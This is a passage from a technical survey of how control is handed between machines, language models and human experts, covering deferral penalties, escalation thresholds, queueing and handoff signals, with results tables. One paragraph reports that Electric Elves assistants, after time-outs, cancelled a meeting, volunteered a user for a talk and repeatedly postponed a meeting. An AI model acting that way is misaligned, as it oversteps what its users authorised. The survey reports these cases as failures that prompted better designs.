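Jacq and colleagues also work out which penalties are worth trying. If $\eta$ is at least as large as the biggest lazy-gap under the default policy, the learner never acts. A designer can estimate this upper limit by running the default policy alone. Below a lower limit, the learner never defers. Calculating the lower limit requires the best policy for the original task, so in practice it has to be approximated.

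In one test, a simulated agent had to cross three rivers by bridge. It received a reward of -100 for falling in and 1 for reaching the goal. The default policy was perfect on land and random on the bridges, and the optimal learner took control only on the bridges. In a second test, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, but it could also stop early for a small reward nearby. Without a penalty for taking control, the learner took the small reward. With a penalty of 0.03, it found the treasure, because leaving many steps to a random default policy kept it exploring. With a penalty of 0.05, it never took control.

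The largest test used six Atari games that are hard to explore, again with a random default policy, and compared the lazy learner with DQN, a standard deep-learning agent that chooses every action itself. On Gravitar, the lazy learner reached almost the full DQN score while acting on fewer than 10% of steps. On Zaxxon it reached 80% of the score with fewer than 30% of steps, and on Frostbite a low penalty doubled the score. Each figure is an average of only three training runs. The results suggest that random moves do well enough on many steps in these games. They don't show how well the method would share control with a competent default policy or a person.

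### Deciding when to call a larger language model

Chen, Du and Mguni (2024), in *All Language Models Large and Small*, apply a similar idea to two language models. Their system, LONDI, uses a small model by default and a large one where it is worth the computation. A third component, the Switcher, learns by trial and error which to use in each state. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(r_t-c\cdot\mathbb{1}\{\text{large model called at }t\}\big)\Big],$$

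where $r_t$ is the reward from the task, $c$ is the cost of a call and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. (The paper describes $c$ as negative, which would turn the cost into a bonus, but the experiments use positive values.) After a call, the large model may also stay on for further steps with a set probability, because the researchers found that this helped on tasks with long plans and rare rewards.

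The approach comes from *impulse control*, the mathematics of systems that run by themselves except at chosen moments, when someone intervenes at a fixed cost. Mguni and colleagues had used learned switches of this kind before. As Chen and colleagues describe these methods, the switch in LICRA determines when to use a costly policy to choose actions, and the switch in MANSA determines when to turn on a resource-intensive form of joint training for several learners. In ROSA and LIGS, the switch determines when to add rewards that guide learning.

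LONDI's results on one task in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, show how sensitive such a system is to the penalty per call. The large model alone scored 77.6 and the small one alone about 43. LONDI scored 73.3 with a penalty of 0.2 but 49.6 with a penalty of 0.3, so a designer who set it slightly too high would have lost most of the gain over the small model.

Chen and colleagues therefore built a second version with a budget for calls in place of a carefully tuned cost. The number of calls left becomes part of the state, so the Switcher can save them for later. On the same task:

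| Budget | Average calls | Score | GPU use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 5.00 | 77.6 | 3,130 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 75.3 | 2,843 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 70.6 | 2,671 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 65.7 | 2,593 |
| Small model only | 0 | 43.3 | 2,451 |

Fewer than one call per run closed about two thirds of the gap between the models. With a budget of 2, calls fell by 66% but GPU use by only 15%. Chen and colleagues report computation savings of up to 30% across their tasks, but on this one even using the small model alone would have saved only 22%.

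They also compared LONDI with other switching methods on a mixture of tasks, allowing half as many calls as the large model alone would make. On ScienceWorld, LONDI scored 0.72 and SwiftSage, which switches by hand-written rules, scored 0.68, a difference within the variation between training runs. In BabyAI-Text, a grid world described in words, LONDI scored 0.87 and SwiftSage 0.43. SwiftSage's rules were designed around ScienceWorld, so the BabyAI-Text result shows the advantage of learning a rule for each environment more than a general weakness of simple rules.

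### What the different guarantees promise

For Lazy-MDPs, Jacq and colleagues prove that each application of their update shrinks the gap between the estimated values and the best ones to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Chen and colleagues prove that a version of LONDI based on Q-learning, a method for estimating the value of actions, converges to the best switching policy. Unlike the regret bound for UCRL2-MC, these convergence theorems do not limit how much the team loses while learning.

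The systems tested also differ from the ones in the theorems. The Atari experiments approximated the values with neural networks, and LONDI was trained with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic. Chen and colleagues say that the budget version keeps to its budget with probability 1, but their implementation only subtracts a penalty when the Switcher exceeds it. They chose this so that the Switcher could learn late in a run where a call would have been valuable. In the results above, the average number of calls stayed within the budget.

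### Delegating without observing actions

All three methods assume that the controllers choose from the same actions, with the same effects. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, in *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, drop this assumption. They train a *delegation manager*, a program that chooses who acts but never observes the individual actions. It learns only from the state, its own choice of controller and the outcome. For the manager, the best value of a state is

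$$V^*(s)=\max_d\sum_a\pi_d(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}T_d(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,d,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\big],$$

where $\pi_d$ is the controller's policy and $R$ is the manager's reward. The transition probabilities $T_d$ have a subscript because the same state may lead to different places depending on who acts. In the researchers' grid world, for example, some controllers move one cell at a time and others two or three, and the manager can't intervene partway through a move. A controller with long steps covers ground quickly in the open but hits walls in narrow corridors.

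The manager estimates the merged probabilities that UCRL2-MC was designed to avoid, so it can't use one controller's experience to learn about another. But it works when actions are hidden or have different effects. Separate layers make better use of the data when two drivers share a steering wheel, while the manager is better suited to a person and a robot doing the same job with different tools. It requires that both controllers can occupy the same states and reach them from somewhere. Fuchs and colleagues report that their manager did much better than other ways of running the team. The manager's reward doesn't depend on who acted before, so the model has no switching cost.

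### Finite states, fixed habits and real people

UCRL2-MC learns by counting, so it needs the same states to occur repeatedly. The simulator makes this possible by describing each state with five entries, but two camera images of a real road are never identical. Adding detail to the description quickly requires many more drives. If the simulator also recorded speed in ten levels, it would have ten times as many states and the main term of the regret bound would be ten times as large. The team would then need roughly a hundred times as many drives to bring the average loss back down. Neural networks avoid this by treating similar states alike, but the regret bound doesn't cover them.

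The counts also give old behaviour the same weight as new. Suppose a learner driver makes the wrong move in 40% of the first 900 observations of some state, then improves and errs in only 10% of the next 100. The estimated error rate is 37%, almost four times the current rate. The algorithm would keep giving that driver too little control, and so would collect few observations to correct the estimate. Forgetting old data would help, but the confidence sets would then stay wide and exploration would never end. Some changes can be tracked by adding a variable to the state, such as hours at the wheel as a sign of tiredness, but each added variable multiplies the number of states. The controllers would also change if the machine and the switching rule were trained together, which Balazadeh and colleagues leave for later work.

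Exploration is the hardest assumption to defend. In the simulator, a collision adds a penalty of 10 and the car drives on. On a real road, an algorithm that hands a driver control in heavy traffic because it has little evidence about them could injure someone. Low regret would not justify that risk, since regret is an expected total that one terrible drive among thousands of good ones can barely change. Even harmless exploration burdens human controllers, who have to put up with handoffs made only to collect data.

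The two-layer structure partly avoids this problem. A manufacturer can learn how the road behaves from every car it has sold, and can learn a customer's habits by recording ordinary drives in which the customer is in control. It can add both kinds of data to the counts before the first automatic handoff. But the data don't show how the customer drives just after being handed control, because ordinary drives include no handoffs.

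## Handing over now or waiting

Even a team that knows its controllers well has to choose when to hand over control. If a machine is in control and doesn't hand over now, it can still do so at the next step. The team should therefore compare handing over now with letting the machine act for one more step and then making the best decisions from there on. The backward recursion already makes this comparison.

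A simpler rule that counts only the error at the current step tends to hand over too late. One that compares the human with a machine that finishes the whole task alone tends to hand over too early, because it ignores later chances to do so. Researchers call both rules *myopic*, so the term alone doesn't show which one is meant.

### When one more step does the damage

Suppose a program manages a patient's HIV treatment and recommends keeping the same drugs until the next visit. There is a 20% chance that the virus will by then be resistant to the whole class of drugs, which nobody can undo. A doctor called in now would change the drugs and prevent this. Let resistance cost 50 if the program stays in control afterwards and 45 if a doctor takes over at that point, and let a call to the doctor cost 3. If no resistance has appeared by the next visit, the danger is over. The expected costs are:

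- Call the doctor now: 3.
- Wait, and call if resistance appears: 0.2 × (45 + 3) = 9.6.
- Never call: 0.2 × 50 = 10.

Neither choice harms the patient yet at this visit, so a rule based on immediate error keeps the program in control to avoid the fee. If resistance appears, the same rule calls the doctor, who can then prevent only 5 of the 50. Calling the doctor now would be worthwhile at any fee below 10. Handing over while everything still looks fine is called *pre-emptive* deferral.

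### Sequential Learning-to-Defer

Joshi and colleagues designed Sequential Learning-to-Defer, or SLTD, to find these moments from records of an expert's past decisions. The machine's policy is fixed, for example because regulators restrict changes to it at each hospital. SLTD compares two *mixture policies*. In one, the machine acts at step $t$, and in the other the expert does. From step $t+1$ on, both follow the same deferral rule, which may call the expert again. If $V_t^{M}(s)$ and $V_t^{H}(s)$ are the expected total rewards of these two policies, SLTD defers when

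$$P\big(V_t^{M}(s) < V_t^{H}(s)-c\big)>\theta.$$

Here $c$ is the amount of reward deducted for each deferral, and $\theta$ is the probability threshold. The probability reflects uncertainty about how the environment works. Suppose a treatment helped in 8 of 10 recorded cases at some step. The true success rate might be 80%, but 65% or 90% would also fit the records. SLTD therefore uses Bayesian inference to draw many plausible environments. It estimates each time step separately, so the environment may change in any way during a run, but records from step 3 don't help to estimate step 4.

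The calculation then works backwards:

1. Start with a rule that never defers, and draw 200 environments that fit the records.
2. At the last step, compute both values for every state in each environment.
3. Count the share of environments in which the machine's value is lower by more than $c$. Defer in that state if the share exceeds $\theta$.
4. Move one step earlier and repeat, using the updated rule for all later steps.

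The whole pass runs five times on resampled records. In the experiments below, SLTD worked best with $\theta$ set to 0.2 and 0.4, so it deferred even when the machine was more likely than not to be good enough.

A threshold on probability ignores the size of the possible harm. Suppose the machine does worse than the expert by 100 in 30 of the 200 environments and better by 1 in the other 170. Keeping the machine in control loses about 14 on average, but with a threshold of 0.2, SLTD would not defer because the machine does worse in only 15% of the environments. The published equations also subtract $c$ only for the deferral being considered and not for later ones, which can make waiting look better than it is.

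### Tests on synthetic, simulated and real data

Joshi and colleagues compared SLTD with five baselines. Two are versions of SLTD, one that considers only the immediate reward and one that assumes an unchanging environment. The third hands over permanently, without access to the expert's policy. The other two, by Madras and colleagues and by Mozannar and Sontag, are methods for single predictions. The table gives the average total reward, without fees, and the share of steps deferred for each method at its best settings.

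| Policy | Synthetic task | Diabetes simulator | HIV, case 1 | HIV, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | -1.80 | 13.20 | 5.84 | 3.29 |
| Expert alone | 5.49 | 34.24 | 14.12 | 5.63 |
| SLTD | 8.03 (51%) | 36.93 (40%) | 14.79 (34%) | 8.75 (46%) |
| Immediate reward only | 5.58 (100%) | 36.82 (41%) | 9.67 (53%) | 4.59 (34%) |
| Unchanging environment | 5.59 (100%) | 34.33 (100%) | 11.02 (63%) | 4.29 (32%) |
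| Permanent handoff | 3.04 (51%) | 13.27 (0%) | not run | not run |
| Madras and colleagues | 5.73 (100%) | 35.39 (33%) | 3.33 (40%) | 4.97 (36%) |
| Mozannar and Sontag | 6.37 (47%) | -15.16 (1%) | 3.82 (29%) | 4.73 (42%) |

The synthetic task has eight states and fifteen steps. State 6 has a reward of -5 and every other state has a reward of 1. In states 2, 3 and 4, the machine favours whichever action is more likely to lead to state 6. Partway through, the environment changes and the risky and safe actions swap. With no fee, SLTD deferred in states 2 to 4, before anything had gone wrong. The immediate-reward version deferred only in state 6. In the best-tuned results, that version deferred at every step, which amounts to using the expert alone. The permanent-handoff baseline also waited until state 6. Its low score is weak evidence against ordinary planning because the baseline lacked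 information that SLTD had.

The diabetes test used an approved simulator of type 1 diabetes, with ten simulated adolescents whose physiology gradually changed into that of other patients over 24 hours. Another learned program acted as the clinician. The immediate-reward version did about as well as SLTD, because insulin acts soon after the dose and pre-emption therefore adds little in a task like this.

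For HIV, Joshi and colleagues used data from 32,960 patients, recorded every four to six months over an average of 14 years. In case 1, the machine follows a first-line therapy and defers to a second-line one. SLTD roughly matched the second-line therapy while using it on about a third of the steps. In case 2, the machine's therapy suits one viral subtype and the expert's suits another, and SLTD did clearly better than either alone. In both cases it far outperformed the immediate-reward version, as expected when resistance builds up slowly. The rewards come from simulated patients in a model fitted to the records, and no real patient was treated this way, so an error in the model could favour the wrong method.

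Drawing one environment instead of 200 cut SLTD's reward on the HIV task from 14.79 to 9.31 in case 1 and from 8.75 to 6.49 in case 2, but hardly changed it on the other two tasks.

### Explaining a deferral by splitting its uncertainty

An expert who receives a case may want to know why. SLTD's answer is to split the variance of the reward at the final step, $r_T$, into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r_T)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\operatorname{Var}(r_T\mid\mu)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_{\mu}\big(\mathbb{E}[r_T\mid\mu]\big),$$

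where $\mu$ is a sampled environment. The left-hand part is randomness that would remain even if the environment were fully known. The other part comes from not knowing which environment is the true one, and more data would reduce it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a clinician who sees a lot of the latter might consult colleagues or depart from usual practice.

In one sample run each from the synthetic task and the diabetes simulator, SLTD first deferred at step 3. Uncertainty about the environment made up about 1% of the total variance in both (0.23 of 26.2 in the synthetic task and 34 of 3,418 in the simulator), so more records would not have made either outcome much more predictable. This only partly justifies deferring. The calculation assumes that the expert acts at the deferred step, so it measures how uncertain the outcome is after the handoff. It doesn't measure how much worse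 the machine would have done, and a doctor faces the same unpredictability in the patient.

### A final handoff as optimal stopping

SLTD hands over one step at a time. When a handoff is final, choosing when to make it is a problem of *optimal stopping*, in which each further observation carries a penalty and the decision to stop can't be reversed. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies this theory to escalation, where a small language model can pass a task to a larger one partway through its answer.

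The small model writes up to $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words). After each one, the system updates $B_t$, the estimated probability that the finished answer will be correct. The evidence is a signal such as how uncertain the model was about the token. If $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the probabilities of a signal $e_t$ in answers that turn out right and wrong, then

$$\log\frac{B_t}{1-B_t}=\log\frac{B_{t-1}}{1-B_{t-1}}+\log\frac{f_1(e_t)}{f_0(e_t)}.$$

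For instance, if the estimate is 0.60 and the next signal is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and the estimate falls to 0.43. The formula treats signals as independent given the outcome, but real tokens are not.

Let $k$ be the cost per token, $x$ the cost of escalating, $w$ the cost of a wrong answer and $r$ the larger model's success rate. The lowest expected cost from an estimate $b$ is

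$$V_L(b)=\min\{x+(1-r)w,\;(1-b)w\},$$

$$V_t(b)=\min\big\{x+(1-r)w,\;k+\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1})\mid B_t=b]\big\}.$$

Shaikh proves that the best policy has a threshold at every step and escalates when the estimate is at or below it. The simpler rule that compares escalating with finishing alone also has a threshold,

$$r-\frac{x}{w}+\frac{(L-t)k}{w},$$

but it is often too high. Take the costs in Shaikh's simulation: 0.002 per token, 0.15 for escalating and 1 for a wrong answer, with a larger model that is right 90% of the time. Suppose the estimate is 0.60 one token before the end. Escalating costs 0.25 and finishing alone about 0.40, so the simple rule escalates. But if the last token would reveal whether the answer is right, waiting for it costs only 0.002 + 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.10. The expected value of the estimate doesn't change while the system waits. Waiting is useful because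 the estimate may move far enough to change the decision.

Over the simulation's 40 tokens, the simple rule's threshold starts at 0.83 and falls to 0.75. The optimal one rises only from 0.02 to 0.08 before jumping to 0.75 at the last token, when no more evidence can arrive. Across 40,000 simulated tasks the policies compared as follows:

| Policy | Correct | Computing cost | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
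| Small model only | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Large model only | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Escalate or finish alone | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 | not reported |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

A well-chosen constant threshold was almost as good as the optimal schedule, although finding it took tuning. Shaikh points out that the combined scores exceed the large model's only because the simulation makes that model equally reliable on easy and hard tasks. The thresholds also depend on an accurate estimate. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing answers the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system escalated less often although it needed to do so more.

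Shaikh also tested escalation on 257 programming tasks with two real models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the system escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer, and solved 74.7%. It generated 2% fewer tokens than the small model alone, because it abandoned many failing answers early. A system that let the small model finish before deciding whether to escalate solved 75.0%, but generated 41% more tokens than the small model alone. These counts treat all tokens alike, but a token from the large model takes over four times as much computation, so the escalating system used more computation than the small model alone. Shaikh used one pair of models and one run, and did not test the optimal schedule.

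Waiting does little harm in this setting because the larger model can start the task afresh after a failed draft, so its success rate $r$ is the same at every step. But an agent that edits files or sends messages may leave its successor in a worse position. If each extra step lowered $r$ by one percentage point, escalating ten steps later would add 0.10 expected errors, five times the price of the ten tokens. The threshold would then need to be higher early on, as in the HIV example.

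### When the expert has a queue

Both methods assume that the expert is available. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that defers questions to a limited pool of experts. Deferred questions join a queue, and a longer queue delays later ones. Deferring a question now therefore uses capacity that a harder one may need later.

Let $b$ be the number of questions in the queue, $n$ the number of reviews the experts can complete in the round, and $U_{t+1}$ the expected future cost for a given queue length. The full cost of one more deferral is

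$$m_t(b)=c_{\text{exp}}+\mathbb{E}\big[U_{t+1}(\max\{b+1-n,0\})-U_{t+1}(\max\{b-n,0\})\big],$$

where $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the cost of the review itself. If a wrong answer costs $w$, the best policy defers when the model's probability of being right is below $1-m_t(b)/w$. Saketos and colleagues prove that this threshold never rises as the queue grows.

In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts complete a review in 35% of rounds. Without congestion, an answer should go to an expert if its chance of being right is below a threshold of 0.75. In the last round the threshold is 0.69 with an empty queue, 0.44 with three questions waiting and 0.27 with five. An answer with a 60% chance of being right should then go to an expert if the queue is empty but not if three questions are waiting. In earlier rounds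 the empty-queue threshold is at most 0.69, because later questions will compete for the same experts.

The system also has to learn how reliable the model is at each level of confidence, and it finds out whether an answer was right only if it defers the question and an expert completes the review. If it relies on the average accuracy seen so far, it can stop deferring after a few lucky answers and never get the labels that would correct its estimate. KL-PBD, the algorithm of Saketos and colleagues, instead uses a cautiously low estimate of the model's accuracy, so it defers more often where it has little evidence and collects the missing labels. UCRL2-MC also collects the data it lacks, but does so by using optimistic estimates for controllers it has rarely observed.

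On 100,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, KL-PBD's regret was about 100, compared with 2,237 for the version that treats its averages as exact. Ignoring the queue led to even higher regret. In a separate test of 50,000 questions, with experts who completed a review in only 20% of rounds, a less cautious variant of KL-PBD had a regret of 36. The same rule without the queue had a regret of 8,605, equivalent to 8,605 wrong answers. When the experts finished every review immediately, the two rules performed identically.

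This model assumes that questions are independent and experts are always right. In a shared task that unfolds over time, waiting in a queue does more harm, because a car keeps moving or a patient's illness keeps developing. The holding cost would then have to depend on the state of each waiting case.

### When nobody answers

A person may also fail to answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, addressed this problem after trouble with Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that managed meetings and other routine business for their research group. The assistants had learned from examples when to ask their users, and acted on their own if no reply came within a time limit. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a time-out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed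 a meeting almost fifty times, five minutes at a time, without accounting for the nuisance to everyone else.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single transfer of control is too rigid. They replaced it with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence that specifies whom to ask, how long to wait and what to do next. An assistant might ask its user about a meeting, postpone it to gain time, and finally decide for itself. They used Markov decision processes to choose the strategy, weighing the quality of the user's decision against the harm of delay to the whole team.

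The same comparison between acting now and acting one step later determines when the assistant should stop waiting. Suppose the user's decision is worth 6 more than the assistant's, and there is a 20% chance of a reply in any minute. Waiting another minute then has an expected benefit of 1.2. If the team loses 0.2 in the first minute, 0.4 in the second and so on, the assistant should wait five minutes, and the sixth just breaks even. There is a 33% chance that no reply comes in five minutes, in which case the assistant should decide. Postponing the meeting is worthwhile if it reduces the loss from further waiting by enough to make up for the disruption.

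A semi-autonomous car that asks its driver to take over and gets no answer may be unable to keep control, because it can't drive the next stretch of road. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, plan for this at two levels, with one planner choosing the route and another managing each transfer of control under uncertainty about the driver. They give conditions guaranteeing that the driver or car in control can always act competently, and they test the approach on road maps of ten cities.

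The machine has to request a handover well before it reaches its limit. If a driver has a 20% chance of responding in each second, the car must give 21 seconds' notice to have a 99% chance of a response, which is about 315 metres at 15 metres per second. That is likely too little notice for a driver who has fallen asleep, since a missed first request makes a reply to the next one less likely. The car therefore needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the driver, such as stopping at the roadside, and has to begin it while there is still somewhere safe to stop.

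## Signals that trigger a handoff at a given step

The planning methods above decide on a handoff by comparing expected costs. A running system can't observe those costs, so it has to rely on signals such as how uncertain a model is about its next action, whether the last few steps achieved anything, or whether the user has pressed pause. Such a signal is useful only if it predicts that the other controller should act.

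### Wrong action, failing task or better controller

A signal may predict that the proposed action is wrong, that the task will fail, or that the other controller would do better. Only the third prediction justifies a handoff, and only if the expected improvement exceeds the switching cost, which is the same comparison that defines the stay-put band.

Suppose a small language model is doing tasks on the web, a larger model can take over, and we treat a handoff as being as bad as a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of failure.

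| Situation | Next action is wrong | Task fails if the small model continues | Task fails if the large model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is about to open the wrong page, but can go back | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| The site wants a code sent to the user's phone | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| It is starting a long form of a kind it handles badly | 5% | 40% | 15% |

When the site asks for the code on the user's phone, the next action is almost certainly wrong and the task will almost certainly fail. The large model can't read the phone either, but the user could enter the code, so the same warning may justify calling a person but not a larger model. Only the long form justifies escalating to the large model, although the next action there is probably fine.

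### Uncertainty about the next action

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, built an agent that uses a small language model by default and hands single steps to a large one. At each step the small model writes out its reasoning and then, in a separate call, picks an action. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so the system can turn the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_L$ of the action's tokens into an uncertainty score:

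$$u=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_i.$$

The paper calls this score perplexity, although it is the logarithm of what is usually called perplexity. A four-token action with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.25, and one with 0.9 for every token scores 0.11. If the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the large model reasons about the situation from scratch, and the system carries out its action without a further check. The small model then proposes the next action, so each handoff lasts one step.

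The researchers tried several scores on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They ran the small model, Qwen3-80B, on 100 tasks, and GPT-5.2 labeled 1,555 of the resulting 2,411 steps correct and 856 incorrect. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect step has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | From the action | From the reasoning |
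|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the tokens | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Sum of the negative log probabilities | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 |

Scores from the action were better in every row, though the difference was small for the sum. Methods that sample several answers and compare them take more computation and did no better than 0.671. The labels identify only wrong actions. GPT-5.2 had instructions to accept any sensible search and reject repetition and wandering, so the labels don't show whether a larger model would have done better at the same step.

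The main test gave the agent 400 tasks in ALFWorld and 200 in MiniGrid, a grid world in which it must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. As a baseline, the researchers also sent steps to the large model at random. With Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, the results were:

| Policy | ALFWorld success | Large-model calls | MiniGrid success | Large-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
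| Small model only | 68.3% | 0 | 85.5% | 0 |
| Random deferral | 77.0% | 1,487 | 93.0% | 892 |
| Deferral by perplexity | 80.8% | 1,447 | 95.0% | 697 |
| Large model only | 78.3% | 9,898 | 99.0% | 3,820 |

On ALFWorld, deferral by perplexity matched GPT-5.2 with about 15% of its calls. But random deferral achieved about 70% of that improvement over the small model. The remaining gap of 3.8 points is not much larger than the statistical uncertainty (the standard deviations are 1.1 points for perplexity and 2.6 for random deferral). Random calls probably help so much because the small model often gets stuck in a loop, and a step from a different model can break the loop whenever it comes. The evidence for perplexity is somewhat stronger on MiniGrid, where it did slightly better than random deferral with 22% fewer calls, though it didn't match GPT-5.2.

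Perplexity was the weakest of the three action scores at detecting wrong steps, yet it gave the best overall results when the agent used it to decide when to defer. On ALFWorld, it triggered most handoffs late in a run. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes less certain as it gets deeper into a failing attempt. By then the model may have used most of its 50 steps, so the signal has the same weakness as the immediate-error rules in the HIV example.

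Very weak models may also give poor signals. Llama 4 Maverick is bad at MiniGrid, and when it was the small model, its uncertain steps were spread almost evenly over the run, though deferral still doubled its success rate.

*YRC-Bench* (Danesh et al., 2025) compares ways of deciding when an agent should ask an expert to take control, across a range of simulated environments. The agents worked in conditions that differed from their training and had no access to the expert's internal workings. The paper suggests that practitioners may prefer signals that can be calculated from a model's raw output scores with little compute, unless the agent's observations are a poor guide to what the task requires. The experts were simulated, so the benchmark doesn't measure how people respond to such requests.

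### Why deferral moves its own threshold

Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold using the 100 runs in which the small model acted alone. They chose the value that would have sent an average of five steps per run to the large model. In the ALFWorld test, the actual average was 3.6 with GPT-5.2 as the large model and 2.9 with Qwen3-480B.

Deferring to a large model can change how often the small model is uncertain, because the large model's actions affect which states the small model reaches and so which scores it produces. Suppose that in 100 runs by the small model alone, 60 go well and contain 2 uncertain steps each, while 40 get stuck and average 9.5. The overall average is 5 per run. Now suppose deferral is turned on and the large model frees half of the stuck runs at its third call, after which those runs have no more uncertain steps. The average falls to 3.7, although neither the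 threshold nor the small model has changed.

Random deferral also fell short, averaging 3.7 calls instead of the planned five, so part of the shortfall is unrelated to uncertainty. The likely reason is that successful runs end sooner and leave fewer steps to defer. Piatrashyn and colleagues consider the shift mild and suggest calibrating again with deferral switched on. Each new threshold changes the runs slightly, so a designer would have to recalibrate until the number of calls settles. Recalibrating matters most if the shift could instead push the number of calls over the budget.

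### Asking the model whether it is making progress

In *AgentCollab*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the model in control report on its own progress. At each step, the model adds a short rationale and a flag to its normal output. The flag is TRUE if the latest steps have brought the task closer to completion and FALSE if they haven't. This signal is closer to a prediction that the task will fail than to a prediction that an action is wrong.

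The large model starts each task and then hands over to the small one. A FALSE flag brings the large model back for a limited number of steps. After $l$ consecutive FALSE flags the limit is

$$B=\min\{B^{\max},\,2+2l\},$$

so it rises from four steps to six and then eight, up to the maximum. Control returns to the small model when the limit runs out or progress resumes.

On 289 Chinese-language web research questions, with models of 7 and 38 billion parameters, the results were:

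| Method | Correct | Speed relative to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 18.3% | 1.54 |
| Random switching | 22.3% | 1.12 |
| AgentCollab | 33.9% | 1.36 |
| Large model only | 34.6% | 1.00 |

Random switching did far worse here than on ALFWorld, but it is a weaker baseline. It picked a model at random at every step, whereas AgentCollab started with the large model and let it keep control for several steps at a time. Comparing AgentCollab with a random policy that has the same start and segments would show how much the flag itself contributes.

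The flag's reliability depends on the model. In a second agent system, WebSailor, about 7% of the checks wrongly indicated progress, compared with 3% in the first system. AgentCollab scored 22.5% in WebSailor, and the large model scored 25.5%. Manual inspection showed that the models corrected more than 95% of the false progress reports at the next step, so frequent checks matter. Checking only every fifth step lowered AgentCollab's score from 33.9% to 31.8% in the first system and from 22.5% to 19.4% in WebSailor, with only a small gain in speed.

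### Reading the first few turns, then starting again

Shaikh's token-by-token estimate predicted whether a small model's answer would be right. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar prediction for software repairs. A bug's description often doesn't show whether the cause is a typo or a fault spread over several modules, but the first few turns of a repair attempt may. So a cheap model works for up to four turns, and another language model, trained on attempts that passed or failed the software's tests, reads the record of those turns and estimates the attempt's chance of success. If the estimate is high enough, the cheap model continues. Otherwise, a stronger model starts again from the original description.

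Restarting discards the cheap model's work, but it also keeps the strong model from inheriting the cheap model's mistakes. Son and colleagues prove that an ideal router that reads the partial record never does worse than one that reads only the description. The theorem treats the extra information as free, but in practice the discarded turns add to the cost of each escalated task.

The router's test used 100 held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the strong one. A summary score for the trade-off between cost and solved issues rose from 0.627 with the description alone to 0.780 after two turns. Yet the estimate became slightly worse at separating the cheap model's successes from its failures, falling from 0.620 to 0.605, where 0.5 is chance. The first score can rise while the second falls because spotting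 a failure doesn't help routing if the strong model would fail too.

The improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar software. The training data included the other 400 issues from SWE-bench Verified. On a second test set, from code repositories that were not in the training data, reading the first turns made almost no difference with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-5 mini as the cheap model, it lowered the score from 0.626 to between 0.482 and 0.547. Son and colleagues attribute this to differences between the repositories.

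### How readily different models escalate

If a model decides when to ask for help, its signal also depends on how much risk it accepts. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured this for single decisions. As in the queueing model without congestion, a model should escalate when its probability of being right is below $1-c_\ell/c_w$, where $c_\ell$ is the cost of an escalation and $c_w$ is the cost of an error.

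Eight models made predictions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. Each prompt included a simple rule for the case and stated how often the rule was right. After making its prediction, the model chose to act on it or escalate to a human. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The last column below converts this threshold into the cost ratio that would make it optimal.

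| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite value |

The prompts in this test didn't mention penalties, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a designer who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would unintentionally cut the implied penalty for an error to a fifth. Model size didn't consistently predict the threshold.

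The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also wrong. The researchers inferred these estimates from how often each model escalated without the stated rule. They ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80% and its actual accuracy 78%, but in individual conditions the estimate was anywhere from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

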